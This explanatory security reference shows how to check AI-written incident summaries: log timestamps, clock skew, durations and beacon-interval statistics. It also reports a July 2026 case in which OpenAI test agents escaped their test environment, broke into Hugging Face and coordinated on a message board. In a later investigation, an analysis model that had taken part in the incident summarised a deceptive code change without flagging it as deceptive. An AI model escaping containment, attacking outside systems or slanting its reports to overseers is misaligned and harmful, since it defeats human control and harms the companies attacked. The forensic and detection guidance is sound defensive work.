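Many Linux servers and network devices send their logs in a format called syslog. The older version, described in RFC 3164, writes times like "Jun 5 14:39:59", with no year or time zone. The newer one, RFC 5424, writes times like "2020-06-05T14:39:59.430166Z", ending in Z for UTC or, for local time, an offset from UTC such as -05:00. Many devices still use the older version, and for their logs the analyst has to look up the time zone in the device's settings.

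The program that displays a log may also change the time. Windows stores event times in UTC, but its Event Viewer shows them in the local time of the computer used to open the log. Analysts in London and New York can copy different times from the same record, and a model that receives both copies may list one event twice.

A numeric UTC offset is clearer than a time zone abbreviation, which can be ambiguous. For example, CST can mean US Central Standard Time (UTC-6) or China Standard Time (UTC+8). If a model uses the wrong one, the event's time will be off by 14 hours.

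Daylight saving changes a time zone's offset from UTC during the year. New York is five hours behind UTC in winter and four in summer. On 1 November 2026, its clocks go back from 02:00 to 01:00, so 01:30 occurs twice, at 05:30 UTC and again at 06:30 UTC. If a log records only "01:30", the event could have happened at either time, although the order of the neighbouring lines may help. The UK changes its clocks a week earlier, on 25 October. London is then four hours ahead of New York for a week instead of the usual five, so a script that always adds five hours to convert New York time to London time will be an hour off for events in that week.

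### Counters, units and rounding

Programs often store a time as a count from a fixed date. The start time in the Zeek record at the beginning of this reference, 14:39:59 UTC on 5 June 2020, looks different in other common formats.

| Format | What it counts | The same moment |
|---|---|---|
| Unix time | Seconds since the start of 1970 | 1591367999 |
| Unix time in milliseconds | Thousandths of a second since the start of 1970 | 1591367999430 |
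| Apple's reference date | Seconds since the start of 2001 | 613060799 |
| Chrome's history database | Millionths of a second since the start of 1601 | 13235841599430166 |
| Windows file time | Ten-millionths of a second since the start of 1601 | 132358415994301660 |

Reading one format as another usually gives an absurd date. If a program treats the Unix seconds as milliseconds, it dates the connection to 19 January 1970, and reading milliseconds as seconds puts it around the year 52,400. The mistake is harder to spot with Apple's count. Reading that as Unix time gives 14:39:59 on 5 June 1989, which is the right day and time but 31 years too early. In a report that leaves out the year, the mistake would be invisible.

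Wrong units are more dangerous in durations than in timestamps, because a duration has no calendar date to reveal the error. A program that counts in milliseconds might log a gap of 80 seconds as 80000. Someone who reads this as seconds will report a gap of 22 hours, 13 minutes and 20 seconds, which is plausible for an intrusion.

Rounding limits how precise a duration can be. If two logs both cut off fractions of a second, the true gap can be almost a second longer or shorter than the difference between the printed times. File timestamps can be less precise than log timestamps. According to Microsoft's documentation, FAT, a file system common on USB sticks, records modification times in steps of two seconds and access times only to the day. FAT also stores times in local time, whereas NTFS, the usual Windows file system, stores them in UTC, so a file moved between the two also needs a time-zone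 check.

### Recomputing the five-hour gap

These faults can occur together, so the analyst works through them in a fixed order.

| Step | In the invented incident |
|---|---|
| Return to the original field | The gateway's own log has 20:58:40 |
| Identify its meaning and time zone | The gateway accepted the mail, and its settings give UTC-5 |
| Convert to UTC, including the date | 01:58:40 the next day |
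| Estimate clock skew from an event that two machines recorded | Unknown so far |
| Recompute the duration | From 01:58:40 to 02:00:00 is 80 seconds |
| State the order only if the gap exceeds the uncertainty | This depends on the gateway's clock |

UTC-5 is five hours behind UTC, so the analyst adds five hours to the gateway's time to convert it to UTC. The model skipped this step and treated 20:58:40 as UTC. It then correctly subtracted 20:58:40 from 02:00:00 the next day and got 5 hours, 1 minute and 20 seconds.

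The wrong gap is exactly five hours longer than the right one. If two sources give times for the same event that differ by almost exactly a whole number of hours, an analyst should suspect the time zone first, because time zones nearly always differ by whole hours (India and a few other places use half-hour or quarter-hour offsets).

The shorter gap makes the mail a more plausible cause. The user may have opened it at once, and something in it may have connected straight away. The timing doesn't prove this, because a connection with another cause could also begin 80 seconds after a mail arrives.

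The word "first" also needs checking. The connection began exactly on the hour, and Zeek installations commonly start a new log file every hour. An analyst who opened only the 02:00 file would miss any connection that ended before 02:00, so the analyst has to search the previous file too. In the invented incident, that file contains no connection to 203.0.113.50.

### When a clock is wrong

Clock skew is the difference between a machine's clock and true time. Most machines correct their clocks over the network, but this can fail for months without anyone noticing. A working login is only weak evidence of an accurate clock, because Windows domains by default allow a computer's clock to differ from the clock of the server that checks its login by up to five minutes, nearly four times the gap between the mail and the connection.

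How much skew matters depends on its size and direction. The table assumes that Zeek's clock was right.

| Gateway clock | True arrival of the mail | Compared with the first connection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 01:58:40 | 80 seconds before |
| 30 seconds slow | 01:59:10 | 50 seconds before |
| 95 seconds slow | 02:00:15 | 15 seconds after |
| 95 seconds fast | 01:57:05 | 175 seconds before |

If the gateway's clock was 95 seconds slow, the mail arrived after the connection and cannot have caused it. The responder would then have to look for an earlier mail or another way in. The AI's summary would be wrong about both the order of the two events and the length of the gap between them.

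To estimate the skew, the analyst looks for an event that both machines recorded. The gateway passes each accepted mail to an internal mail server, and Zeek logs that connection if its sensor can see the traffic. Suppose the gateway recorded the start of a connection at 20:58:41, and Zeek recorded the same start at 02:00:16 UTC. The times differ by 5 hours, 1 minute and 35 seconds, of which five hours come from the time zone and 95 seconds are skew. The gateway's clock was slow, so the analyst adds 95 seconds to its times. Subtracting by mistake would make the mail look just over three minutes earlier than it was.

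A single match isn't enough, because the two machines may not have recorded the same moment. The gateway might write its line after a delay, or the analyst might have matched the wrong connection. Several matches from shortly before and after the mail give a range for the skew. If the range is 94 to 97 seconds, the mail arrived 14 to 17 seconds after the connection, so the order is clear. If the range is 60 to 95 seconds, the mail arrived between 20 seconds before the connection and 15 seconds after it, so the report should state that the order is unknown.

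Clock skew measured a week later may not apply to the night of the incident, since the clock could have drifted, or an administrator or an attacker with enough access could have changed it. Windows can record a clock change in its security log as event 4616, "The system time was changed", and the analyst should look for this event before using any times from a Windows machine.

An analyst can sometimes avoid the problem by finding one machine that recorded both events. If 10.0.4.17 logged the opening of the mail and the start of the connection, the order holds even if its clock was an hour wrong, provided nobody changed the clock in between. Some events can also happen in only one order. A server can't answer a request before receiving it, so if the logs show the answer first, at least one clock or conversion must be wrong.

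If no event appears in both logs and no single machine recorded both the mail and the connection, an analyst can still report that the gateway accepted the mail at 01:58:40 UTC by its own clock and that the first connection began at 02:00:00 UTC by Zeek's. This doesn't establish that the mail caused the connection, but it will remain true even if one of the clocks turns out to be wrong.

### How long the Hugging Face intrusion lasted

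A duration can be wrong even when every clock and time zone is right, because it also depends on which events mark the start and end. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face published a detailed account on 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and later corrected its description of how long the attack lasted.

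According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the correction separated two periods: the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, and the agents' activity inside Hugging Face's systems, which lasted only about two and a half. For the first two days, the agents worked elsewhere, mainly from a computer they had taken over at another provider.

Hugging Face's own text supports both figures. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the recovered actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, which is 4 days, 11 hours and 46 minutes, or 4.49 days. The shorter figure appears in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, where skybrian quotes the company's description of "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure".

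The shorter figure is harder to recompute because Dubach gives only dates, 11 July for the entry into Hugging Face's systems and 13 July for the end of access. Those dates allow anything from just over one day to just under three. If the activity continued until the last recovered action, and "roughly" means to the nearest half day, the agents must have got in before about 08:14 UTC on 11 July. They probably got in somewhat earlier, because noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* places the last action after the security team had cut network access.

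Hugging Face's first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), says that AI agents helped the company reconstruct the timeline. But neither that notice nor Dubach connects the original duration wording to an AI. A person can easily make the same mistake by treating the time between the first and last entries in a table as the length of the break-in.

Dubach notes that the duration determines how much exposure a company assumes, which logs it searches and which protections were active at each point. In noze's account, 4,914 of the 17,613 recovered actions (28%) took place on 9 and 10 July, before the entry. An investigator who searched only the shorter period would miss all of them, including the escape from OpenAI's test environment. But using the longer period for Hugging Face's internal systems would overstate how long the agents had access to the company's secrets by about two days.

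Other accounts measure from different events. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) dates the start of the incident to 7 July, when OpenAI launched the test runs that led to it. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* covers only files that the agents uploaded to two public repositories.

| What the period covers | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Length |
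|---|---|---|---|
| The incident, counted from the first test runs | 7 July | 13 July | Between five and seven days |
| All recovered actions | 9 July, 02:28 | 13 July, 14:14 | 4 days 11 h 46 min |
| Activity inside Hugging Face | 11 July | 13 July | About two and a half days |
| Uploads to two repositories | 11 July, 17:01:52 | 12 July, 01:38:36 | 8 h 36 min 44 s |

SC Media gives the last of these as eight hours and thirty-six minutes, dropping the 44 seconds. The period crosses midnight, so a program that ignored the dates and took the difference between the clock times would get 15 hours, 23 minutes and 16 seconds. The times are also upload times, and an agent could have stolen a file well before uploading it, so they don't show when each theft took place.

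Even the 4.49 days may be too short, because the period begins with the first action that investigators recovered. According to the passage Schneier quotes, they rebuilt the actions partly from the agents' own logs on the outside computer, then matched them with Hugging Face's logs. If entries for earlier actions were lost, the campaign began earlier. Clock skew can also affect the matching of logs from two organisations. An error of a minute or two would hardly change a total of several days, but it could reverse the order of two commands. For future tests of this kind, Dubach recommends recording the model's actions, logins and network traffic on one clock.

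### Durations in news reports

A model that summarises an incident may take its dates from news coverage, which often changes or omits the start and end. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) gives both of Hugging Face's durations but presents them as waiting times. It reports that an agent was in the company's system for about two and a half days before carrying out more than 17,600 hacking actions. The daily counts contradict this, because the actions began on 9 July and continued throughout the campaign. Both numbers are close to Hugging Face's and only the word "before" is wrong, so a check that compared only numbers would miss the error.

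Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which relies on Reuters, reports that OpenAI took a week to discover the escape and break-in. The article dates the escape attempt to 9 July, the first attack on Hugging Face to 11 July and OpenAI's discovery of the evidence to the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI therefore found the evidence about a week after the attack began, but nine or ten days after the escape attempt. A company comparing its own detection time with OpenAI's would need to measure both times from the escape attempt or both from the first attack.

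Checking that a weekday matches its date takes a few seconds and can expose a dating error, whatever the cause. Willison (2026) writes that the attack ran for five days, "from Thursday 8th to Monday 13th July", but 8 July 2026 was a Wednesday. The first recovered action was at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July, which was 19:28 on Wednesday in California, so the phrase may combine a UTC weekday with a Californian date. It may also be an ordinary slip.

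"Five days" is also defensible, because the campaign touched five calendar dates, from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, labels its opening as day 1 of 5. Subtracting the start time from the end time gives four and a half days. If a model reports one figure and a colleague finds the other, neither is necessarily wrong, and the analyst can explain the difference by giving the start and end times next to the duration.

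## Checking a claimed beacon

The remaining claim in the invented summary is that 10.0.4.17 contacted 203.0.113.50 every 78 seconds. An analyst can recompute the interval from the start times in the connection records in a few minutes, but needs other evidence to determine whether the connections are hostile.

### From ten start times to nine intervals

The analyst first selects all connections from one source address to one destination address and port. Leaving out the port could mix two programs that use the same server, and the resulting intervals would describe neither of them. The next step is to sort the connections by start time and subtract each start from the one after it. If the invented connections went to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, this command does the work on a Zeek log:

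```
zeek-cut ts id.orig_h id.resp_h id.resp_p < conn.log |
  awk '$2 == "10.0.4.17" && $3 == "203.0.113.50" && $4 == 443 {print $1}' |
  sort -n |
  awk 'NR > 1 {print $1 - previous} {previous = $1}'
```

The start times all come from one sensor, so a wrong time zone or a constant clock error would not change the intervals between them. The second column below shows the command's output for the invented log.

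| Start | Seconds since the previous start | Distance from the median (61) |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | | |
| 02:01:02 | 62 | 1 |
| 02:01:58 | 56 | 5 |
| 02:03:01 | 63 | 2 |
| 02:04:00 | 59 | 2 |
| 02:09:00 | 300 | 239 |
| 02:10:01 | 61 | 0 |
| 02:10:59 | 58 | 3 |
| 02:12:02 | 63 | 2 |
| 02:13:00 | 58 | 3 |

No interval is 78 seconds long. The model divided the whole period, 13 minutes or 780 seconds, by the ten connections. But ten connections have only nine intervals between them, so the average is 780 ÷ 9, or 86.7 seconds.

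A person with a spreadsheet can easily make the same mistake. In a lab exercise from Active Countermeasures, the company that makes the beacon-hunting tool RITA, students use the program tshark to print the time since the previous packet, then calculate the mean and other statistics in a spreadsheet. Because tshark prints 0 for the first packet, an analyst who printed the invented connections this way and averaged the whole column would get exactly 78.

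The packets in that exercise are about 1.07 seconds apart, except for one interval of 0.09 seconds followed by one of 0.96. These add up to about one normal interval, so an extra packet probably split it in two. Subtracting packet times works here because each message seems to fit in one packet. An ordinary web connection contains many packets only milliseconds apart, so the same command would return mostly tiny intervals.

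Cadet and colleagues made a similar check on captured traffic from a network infected with the IcedID malware. Their AI system had labelled the domain skansnekssky.com as command and control. They measured the connections with tshark and found intervals of about 302 seconds, varying by less than a second, over at least 69 sessions. The connections stayed regular for more than five and a half hours, which is much better evidence of a pattern than nine intervals in 13 minutes. The reference answers for the case didn't include the interval, so they couldn't have been used to confirm it.

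### Why the mean and the median disagree

The correct mean, 86.7 seconds, describes the connections no better than 78 does. The 300-second gap pulls it far above the other eight intervals, which run from 56 to 63 seconds. The median, the middle value once the intervals are in order of size, is 61:

56, 58, 58, 59, **61**, 62, 63, 63, 300

The analyst also needs to know how much the intervals vary. For the sample standard deviation, the analyst squares each interval's distance from the mean, adds the squares, divides by one less than the number of intervals, and takes the square root. The squares add up to 51,248, and the gap contributes 89% of that sum. The standard deviation is √(51,248 ÷ 8), or 80.0 seconds. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the intervals' distances from their median. In order, the distances in the table are 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 239, so the MAD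 is 2 seconds.

| Statistic | All nine intervals | Without the 300-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 86.7 s | 60.0 s |
| Sample standard deviation | 80.0 s | 2.6 s |
| Median | 61 s | 60 s |
| Median absolute deviation | 2 s | 2 s |

*Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) treats a low standard deviation as a sign of periodic traffic. By that rule, a single gap would make the invented connections look irregular. The choice of average also affects any search for other infected machines. Searching within five seconds of the model's 78 (73 to 83 seconds) matches none of the nine intervals, while searching within five seconds of the median (56 to 66 seconds) matches eight.

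The median and MAD have the opposite weakness, because they would be just as low if the gap had lasted five hours. In sample output from an older version of RITA, one machine made 210 connections to a server. Of the 209 intervals, 109 were 300 seconds long, and the longest and shortest differed by more than eight hours. RITA still reported a spread of 0, since the MAD is always 0 when more than half the intervals are identical.

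The analyst should therefore plot the intervals in time order before trusting these statistics. The invented intervals form a nearly flat line with one spike. A plot can also reveal that a program changed its behaviour partway through. Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation tool that criminals also use, has an implant called Beacon. According to HelpSystems' *Asynchronous and Interactive Operations*, Beacon checks in every 60 seconds by default, but several times a second when the operator wants commands to run immediately. An hour at the default rate followed by two minutes at five connections a second would give a median interval of 0.2 seconds, even though the intervals in the first hour were 60 seconds long.

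### The five-minute gap

The 300-second gap is five times as long as a 60-second interval, so four connections may be missing. If they are, the machine made 14 connections, and the 13 intervals between them average exactly 60 seconds. To find out whether connections are missing, the analyst looks at other traffic between 02:04 and 02:09.

| What the log contains for those five minutes | Likely explanation |
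|---|---|
| No records from any machine | The sensor or the log collection failed |
| Records from other machines but none from 10.0.4.17 | The machine was asleep or offline |
| Connections from 10.0.4.17 to another outside address, about a minute apart | The program switched to a second server |
| Only unrelated traffic from 10.0.4.17 | The program paused or could not connect |

The third explanation would be the most urgent, because blocking only 203.0.113.50 would leave the other server reachable. The analyst should also repeat the search without specifying the port, in case the program briefly used a different port.

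### How jitter changes the average

Beacon's operator can set a delay and a percentage of jitter. HelpSystems gives the example "sleep 300 20", which makes the program wait a random time between 240 and 300 seconds after each check-in. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average wait is 270 seconds, not 300. A delay *D* with jitter *j* gives an average of *D*(1 − *j*/2). An analyst who knew the setting and searched for intervals within five seconds of 300 would find only about one in twelve of them.

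Active Countermeasures' *Malware of the Day* compares predictions like these with real Cobalt Strike traffic. The measurement software drops fractions of a second.

| Delay and jitter | Predicted intervals | What the test found |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s, 25% | 22 to 30 s, most often 26 | As predicted |
| 30 s, 10% | 27 to 30 s | As predicted, with one interval of 33 s |
| 30 s, none | 30 s | 2,859 intervals of 30 s, and one each of 2, 28 and 174 s |
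| 300 s, 25% | 225 to 300 s | The right range, but many small peaks |

The third test produced 2,859 connections in a day instead of the expected 2,880. A simpler explanation than missing connections is that the wait begins after each check-in ends, so the time between starts is the wait plus the length of the check-in. If the capture lasted exactly 24 hours, an average interval of 30.15 seconds would account for nearly all of the shortfall, and the software would still have displayed it as 30.

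The small peaks in the last test are also unsurprising, because a day contains only about 330 intervals of that length, spread over 76 possible values, or about four per value. Grouping the intervals into ten-second bands would make the overall shape easier to see.

Definitions of jitter vary. In a talk transcript from Antisyphon Training, a ten-second interval with 20% jitter ranges from 8 to 12 seconds, so jitter can lengthen the wait as well as shorten it. Without the gap, the invented intervals would fit either a 60-second delay with 7% jitter in both directions or a 63-second delay with 12% jitter that only shortens it. An analyst can report the intervals in the log, but needs a copy of the malware or its settings to name the configured delay.

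A third possibility, a scheduled task that runs every minute by the clock, explains the start times better. All ten fall within two seconds of a whole minute, including those after the gap. A program that waited a random time after each connection would drift, because one late connection delays all the later ones. With this much variation, it would typically be about nine seconds off after 13 minutes. Malware can use scheduled tasks too, but the analyst can now check the scheduled tasks on 10.0.4.17.

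### Patterns that the log hides or changes

Even correct subtraction can give the wrong interval if the log doesn't contain one line for each contact between one program and one server.

| Cause | Effect on the intervals | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Several machines share one source address | Connections from different machines mix | Use records from inside the shared network |
| Several sites share one destination address | Connections to different sites mix | Group by site name instead of address |
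| A proxy forwards the traffic | Every site appears under the proxy's address | Use the proxy's own log |
| The sensor records only a sample | Intervals become multiples of the real one | Find an unsampled source |
| A connection stays open | Many messages produce one line and no intervals | Look at connection lengths or individual packets |
| The program contacts several servers in turn | Intervals to each server become longer | Combine the servers before subtracting |

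Shared destinations are common because content delivery networks host many companies' sites on the same addresses. According to Active Countermeasures' *Intro to RITA v5!*, analysts using older versions of RITA needed one command for beacons to an address and another for command and control through these networks. The second command grouped connections by the site name a program sends when it opens an encrypted connection. The current version lists both kinds of result together.

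Active Countermeasures also tested a beacon that used two redirectors, which are servers that pass traffic on to the attacker's own server. When Beacon alternated between them, each redirector received a connection about half as often, so a 30-second delay looked like a 60-second one. When it chose at random, the intervals between connections to one redirector were close to multiples of the delay (30, 58, 90, 118 and 150 seconds), and each was about half as common as the one before. A sensor that recorded a random half of the connections would produce much the same pattern.

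Random choice between two servers probably doesn't explain the invented gap. If the choice were random, on average half of the nine intervals would last about two minutes or longer, but only one does. The chance of one or fewer is less than 2%.

### How RITA scores connections

RITA stands for Real Intelligence Threat Analytics. It is an open-source program that reads Zeek logs and ranks connections by how much they resemble command and control. In normal use, it examines the previous 24 hours of traffic every hour. pkg.go.dev's *config* (2024) documents the settings for version 5.0.8, which newer versions have since replaced. The beacon score has four weighted parts:

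- **Timestamps:** how regular the intervals are
- **Data size:** how similar the amounts of data are
- **Duration:** over how many hours the connections continued
- **Histogram:** the shape of the connections' distribution, including whether it has two peaks

For the first part, Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, describes two measures. One is the MAD, and the other is Bowley skewness, which uses the quartiles, the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the sorted intervals:

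(*Q*₁ + *Q*₃ − 2*Q*₂) ÷ (*Q*₃ − *Q*₁)

The skewness is 0 if the middle half of the intervals is symmetrical and moves toward 1 or −1 as it becomes more lopsided. By one common method, the quartiles of the invented intervals are 58, 61 and 63, which gives a skewness of (58 + 63 − 122) ÷ 5 = −0.2. The 300-second gap does not affect this result. Skewness near 0 and a low MAD both raise the score.

RITA converts the result into a severity of none, low, medium or high. It then adjusts the score using other evidence, such as how many internal machines contact the server, and only these adjustments can raise a connection to critical. Organisations can change the weights and thresholds, so two teams can rate the same traffic differently. An AI report that cites a RITA score should also give the version and settings.

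RITA also requires a minimum number of connections to score traffic. Sohail used 60-second runs to test whether RITA would mistake the traffic of AI agents for beaconing. All eleven traffic patterns scored 0.0, including two that imitated command and control at regular intervals. Sohail explains that these two produced fewer than 12 connection records per run, too few for RITA to score. One of them was supposed to make about ten requests a second, so hundreds of requests presumably shared a few open connections.

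Sohail attributes the agents' zero scores to their irregular timing and calls this a genuine gap in detection. The test doesn't establish that. On the usual reading of its settings, the main agent pattern made only about a dozen requests a minute, so it may also have fallen below the minimum. One agent pattern also scored 0.0 even though its timing was highly regular.

The ten connections in the invented incident would probably score 0 for the same reason. An AI that summarised this as "RITA found no beaconing" would be treating a lack of data as evidence that there was no beacon. If the minimum is about 12, a beacon that checks in less than once every two hours will make too few connections in RITA's 24-hour window to reach it.

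Sohail also writes that scores of 0.8 or more are actionable under guidelines from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, although a chart in the paper uses a threshold of 0.85. In its listing of RITA, CISA says it does not attest to the suitability or effectiveness of the tools it lists. A responder should not treat either number as an official threshold.

### Autocorrelation and Fourier transforms

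Subtracting consecutive connection start times works badly when unrelated connections fall between the regular ones. If two programs on one machine each contact the same server once a minute, the second 20 seconds after the first, the intervals alternate between 20 and 40 seconds, and none is 60.

Autocorrelation can still find the pattern. It compares a series with a copy of itself shifted in time and measures how well they match at each shift. In the invented incident, the analyst can round the starts to the nearest ten seconds, which gives 0, 60, 120, 180, 240, 540, 600, 660, 720 and 780 seconds after 02:00:00. At a shift of 60 seconds, eight connections in the copy line up with connections in the original. At 120 seconds, six do, because multiples of the true period also match. At 80 seconds, the nearest ten-second shift to the model's 78, none do. The gap removes only one match at 60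 seconds, but it badly distorted the mean.

*The Internet Pendulum* (2017) used the method on internet routing. Networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and for experiments, some of them announce test addresses, withdraw them after two hours and announce them again two hours later. These test addresses are also called beacons. After the researchers allowed for different results from a few observation points, autocorrelation showed a single four-hour period for each of 14 such addresses in 24 hours of data, and all of this regular traffic was harmless.

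A Fourier transform treats the series as a sum of regular waves and finds the strongest ones. It is most useful for a long log with hundreds of cycles, especially if several programs with different periods contact the same server. Brief events that recur every 60 seconds produce peaks at 30, 20 and 15 seconds as well as at 60, and a program's random waits blur the peaks if they add up over time. For ten connections, neither method adds much to a list of the intervals.

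Another approach is to group similar intervals. *Algorithms Used Within Beacon Huntress*, from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describes how the institute's tool does this with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm. With suitable settings, DBSCAN would group eight of the invented intervals together and leave out the 300-second gap.

### How often beacon detectors are wrong

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. *MORTON* (2020) tested methods for finding infected machines from their DNS queries, the look-ups that turn site names into addresses. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a common choice for automated systems, every method except the paper's own detected nothing. The lowest rate at which every method caught at least one infected machine was 14.4%.

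On a network with 10,000 harmless machine-server pairs, a 14.4% false-positive rate would produce 1,440 false alarms. If the network also had ten real beacons and the detector caught them all, about one alarm in 145 would be right. At a 1% rate, one in 11 would be right. Even a good detector's alert is therefore a reason to start checking. MORTON's designers ran the comparison themselves. The competing methods are now at least six years old, so newer detectors may well do better.

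*Whetstones* (2026) reports a lower false-positive rate from a much smaller test. It measured the time between events in programs on a computer, not between network connections, and calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). A threshold of 1.5 caught all 15 processes of an adaptive malware agent and wrongly flagged 1 of 15 harmless ones, or 6.7%. With so few harmless processes, the true rate could plausibly range from under 1% to about 32%.

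A coefficient below the threshold also doesn't mean that events are regular in the ordinary sense. Events that occur at random, at a constant average rate, have a coefficient of about 1 and would fall below it. The threshold seems to separate the agent's activity from harmless activity that comes in bursts separated by long gaps. The invented connections have a coefficient of 80.0 ÷ 86.7, or 0.92, and would be flagged, but so would many connections with no pattern.

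In Active Countermeasures' tests with Cobalt Strike, RITA rated the beacon with 25% jitter as critical, one of three critical results among about 100 connections. The post doesn't identify the other two, and the tests don't provide a false-positive rate.

### Regular but harmless

Like update checkers, the programs that keep a computer's clock correct contact their servers on a timer. Traditional clients for the Network Time Protocol (NTP) wait 64 to 1,024 seconds between requests by default, so a healthy machine can contact its server about once a minute for long periods. NTP normally uses port 123, which is another reason to include the port in the first search. The speaker in the Antisyphon transcript warns that connections with high RITA scores include a lot of Google and Microsoft traffic.

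Malware can also be less regular than harmless software. A Beacon with a 30-second delay and the maximum jitter of 99% can wait almost any time up to 30 seconds, while an update checker may connect on schedule for years. A stricter limit on variation may therefore remove hostile connections and keep harmless ones.

The most useful additional evidence is usually the name of the program that made the connections. Zeek monitors network traffic and doesn't record which program produced it, so the analyst needs logs from 10.0.4.17 itself. Sysmon, a free logging tool from Microsoft, can record the program behind each connection, along with the time and source port, which the analyst can use to find the matching Zeek record. Elastic's *Network Beaconing* describes a detector that groups network data by machine and program from the start, which keeps an update checker's connections separate from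 those of other programs on the machine.

Malware can copy a familiar program's name or run inside a trusted program, so the analyst should check the file's location, hash and digital signature, and find out what started the program. A scheduled task that the company's own software installed months ago would be an ordinary explanation for connections at regular intervals. The case for malware is much stronger if the task appeared a minute after the user opened the phishing email.

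Other evidence can help when no such logs exist, though each kind has harmless explanations or blind spots.

| Evidence | What makes the connections more suspicious | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | No machine on the network had contacted the server before that night | New software also contacts new servers, and an attacker who has been there for months looks familiar |
| Prevalence | Only one or two machines contact it | A specialist application can do the same, and an infection on many machines looks normal |
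| User agent (the text a program sends to identify itself) | No other connection uses the same text | A misconfigured program can also have a unique one |
| Content type | The server's description doesn't match the data | Many harmless servers describe their data wrongly |
| Volume | Far more data than usual leaves the network | Scheduled backups do this too |

RITA uses the first four of these to adjust its severity ratings. In one of the Cobalt Strike tests, it reported a content-type mismatch because the server labeled its reply plain text but the web address had no file ending such as ".txt". The mismatch is weak evidence because many ordinary web addresses have no ending either. The test's unique user agent is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the lab had only about 100 connections to compare it with.

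First contact and prevalence need a long record of the whole network. RITA switches both off when an analyst loads a packet capture, because a capture covers a short period and perhaps only part of the network. An AI that receives only the capture has the same limitation, so it could not support a statement such as "this server is new to the network".

*Command & Control* (2014), a review of malware techniques, recommends comparing traffic with a baseline for the same hour, machine and service. It also suggests checking DNS records for odd patterns, such as a domain whose IP address keeps changing or a series of domains that a machine uses only once each. The DNS checks would not help if the program on 10.0.4.17 connects directly to an IP address without looking up a domain.

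Without evidence of this kind, the analyst can still replace the model's sentence with one the records support: 10.0.4.17 opened ten connections to 203.0.113.50 on port 443 between 02:00:00 and 02:13:00 UTC, eight of the nine intervals lasted 56 to 63 seconds, and the other lasted 300 seconds.

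## Checking investigations too large to read

The invented incident contains ten connections and 72 login attempts, so an analyst can check every claim about it. Hugging Face counted 17,613 recorded actions in the July 2026 attack on it. Reading them at two minutes each would take one person 587 hours, or almost 15 working weeks. In cases like this, security teams let analysis agents do most of the reading, and people check only some of the findings. How much they can trust the rest depends on how they choose which findings to check and whether they also search for things the agents left out.

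### What Hugging Face published about its analysis

In its first notice, Hugging Face reports that it ran analysis agents over the full log of the attacker's actions. The agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials within the company.

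The notice contains no error rate and doesn't describe how anyone checked the agents' output. That is understandable so soon after an attack, but readers can't judge the results without this information. The decoy labels are probably the riskiest results, because a false one leads responders to stop looking at something that matters, whereas a false indicator of compromise only wastes a search.

Hugging Face was also working with outside forensic specialists, but noze still listed independent forensic confirmation as missing after Hugging Face published its detailed timeline on 27 July. The later correction to the attack's duration doesn't give an error rate either.

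### An investigation with a published method

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published far more about their methods. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026, studying how its agents had behaved during the same incident. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. They also had a copy of a message board the agents had used, with more than 70,000 messages and files.

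The three researchers gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and spent about $400,000 in free API credits. The agents searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, and rated every example from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated examples and some random ones, then wrote their conclusions.

This produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too long for the researchers to check in full. They spot-checked what they could, but for three of the twelve searches they did not have time to absorb much of the final analysis.

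They disclose several errors that they didn't notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A program could have caught both mistakes by counting the records behind the figure and by comparing the two sets directly.

The agents' summaries were harder to check. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful code change with a harmless description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Every fact in such a summary can match the transcript, so only someone who reads the transcript will notice the slant. The researchers could read the transcripts for only a fraction of cases, and they warn that their overall impressions may reflect the model's biases.

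Even correct quotations can support a wrong reading. Wijk and colleagues first thought "PHASEONE", a word in many of the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

The researchers also admit using some results without knowing exactly how an agent had produced them. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, sorted messages by topic, and nobody had time to check what context it received with each message. They believe its set of about 110,000 messages was too large, partly because it probably included messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

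Sol had taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents' activity. The researchers saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. They expect other errors remain. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, though no team could have read that much material in the time available.

### What a random sample can show

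Suppose an AI has labelled 17,000 events. An analyst checks a random sample of 60 labels against the source records and finds that all 60 are right. Some of the other labels may still be wrong, and the analyst can calculate how many could be.

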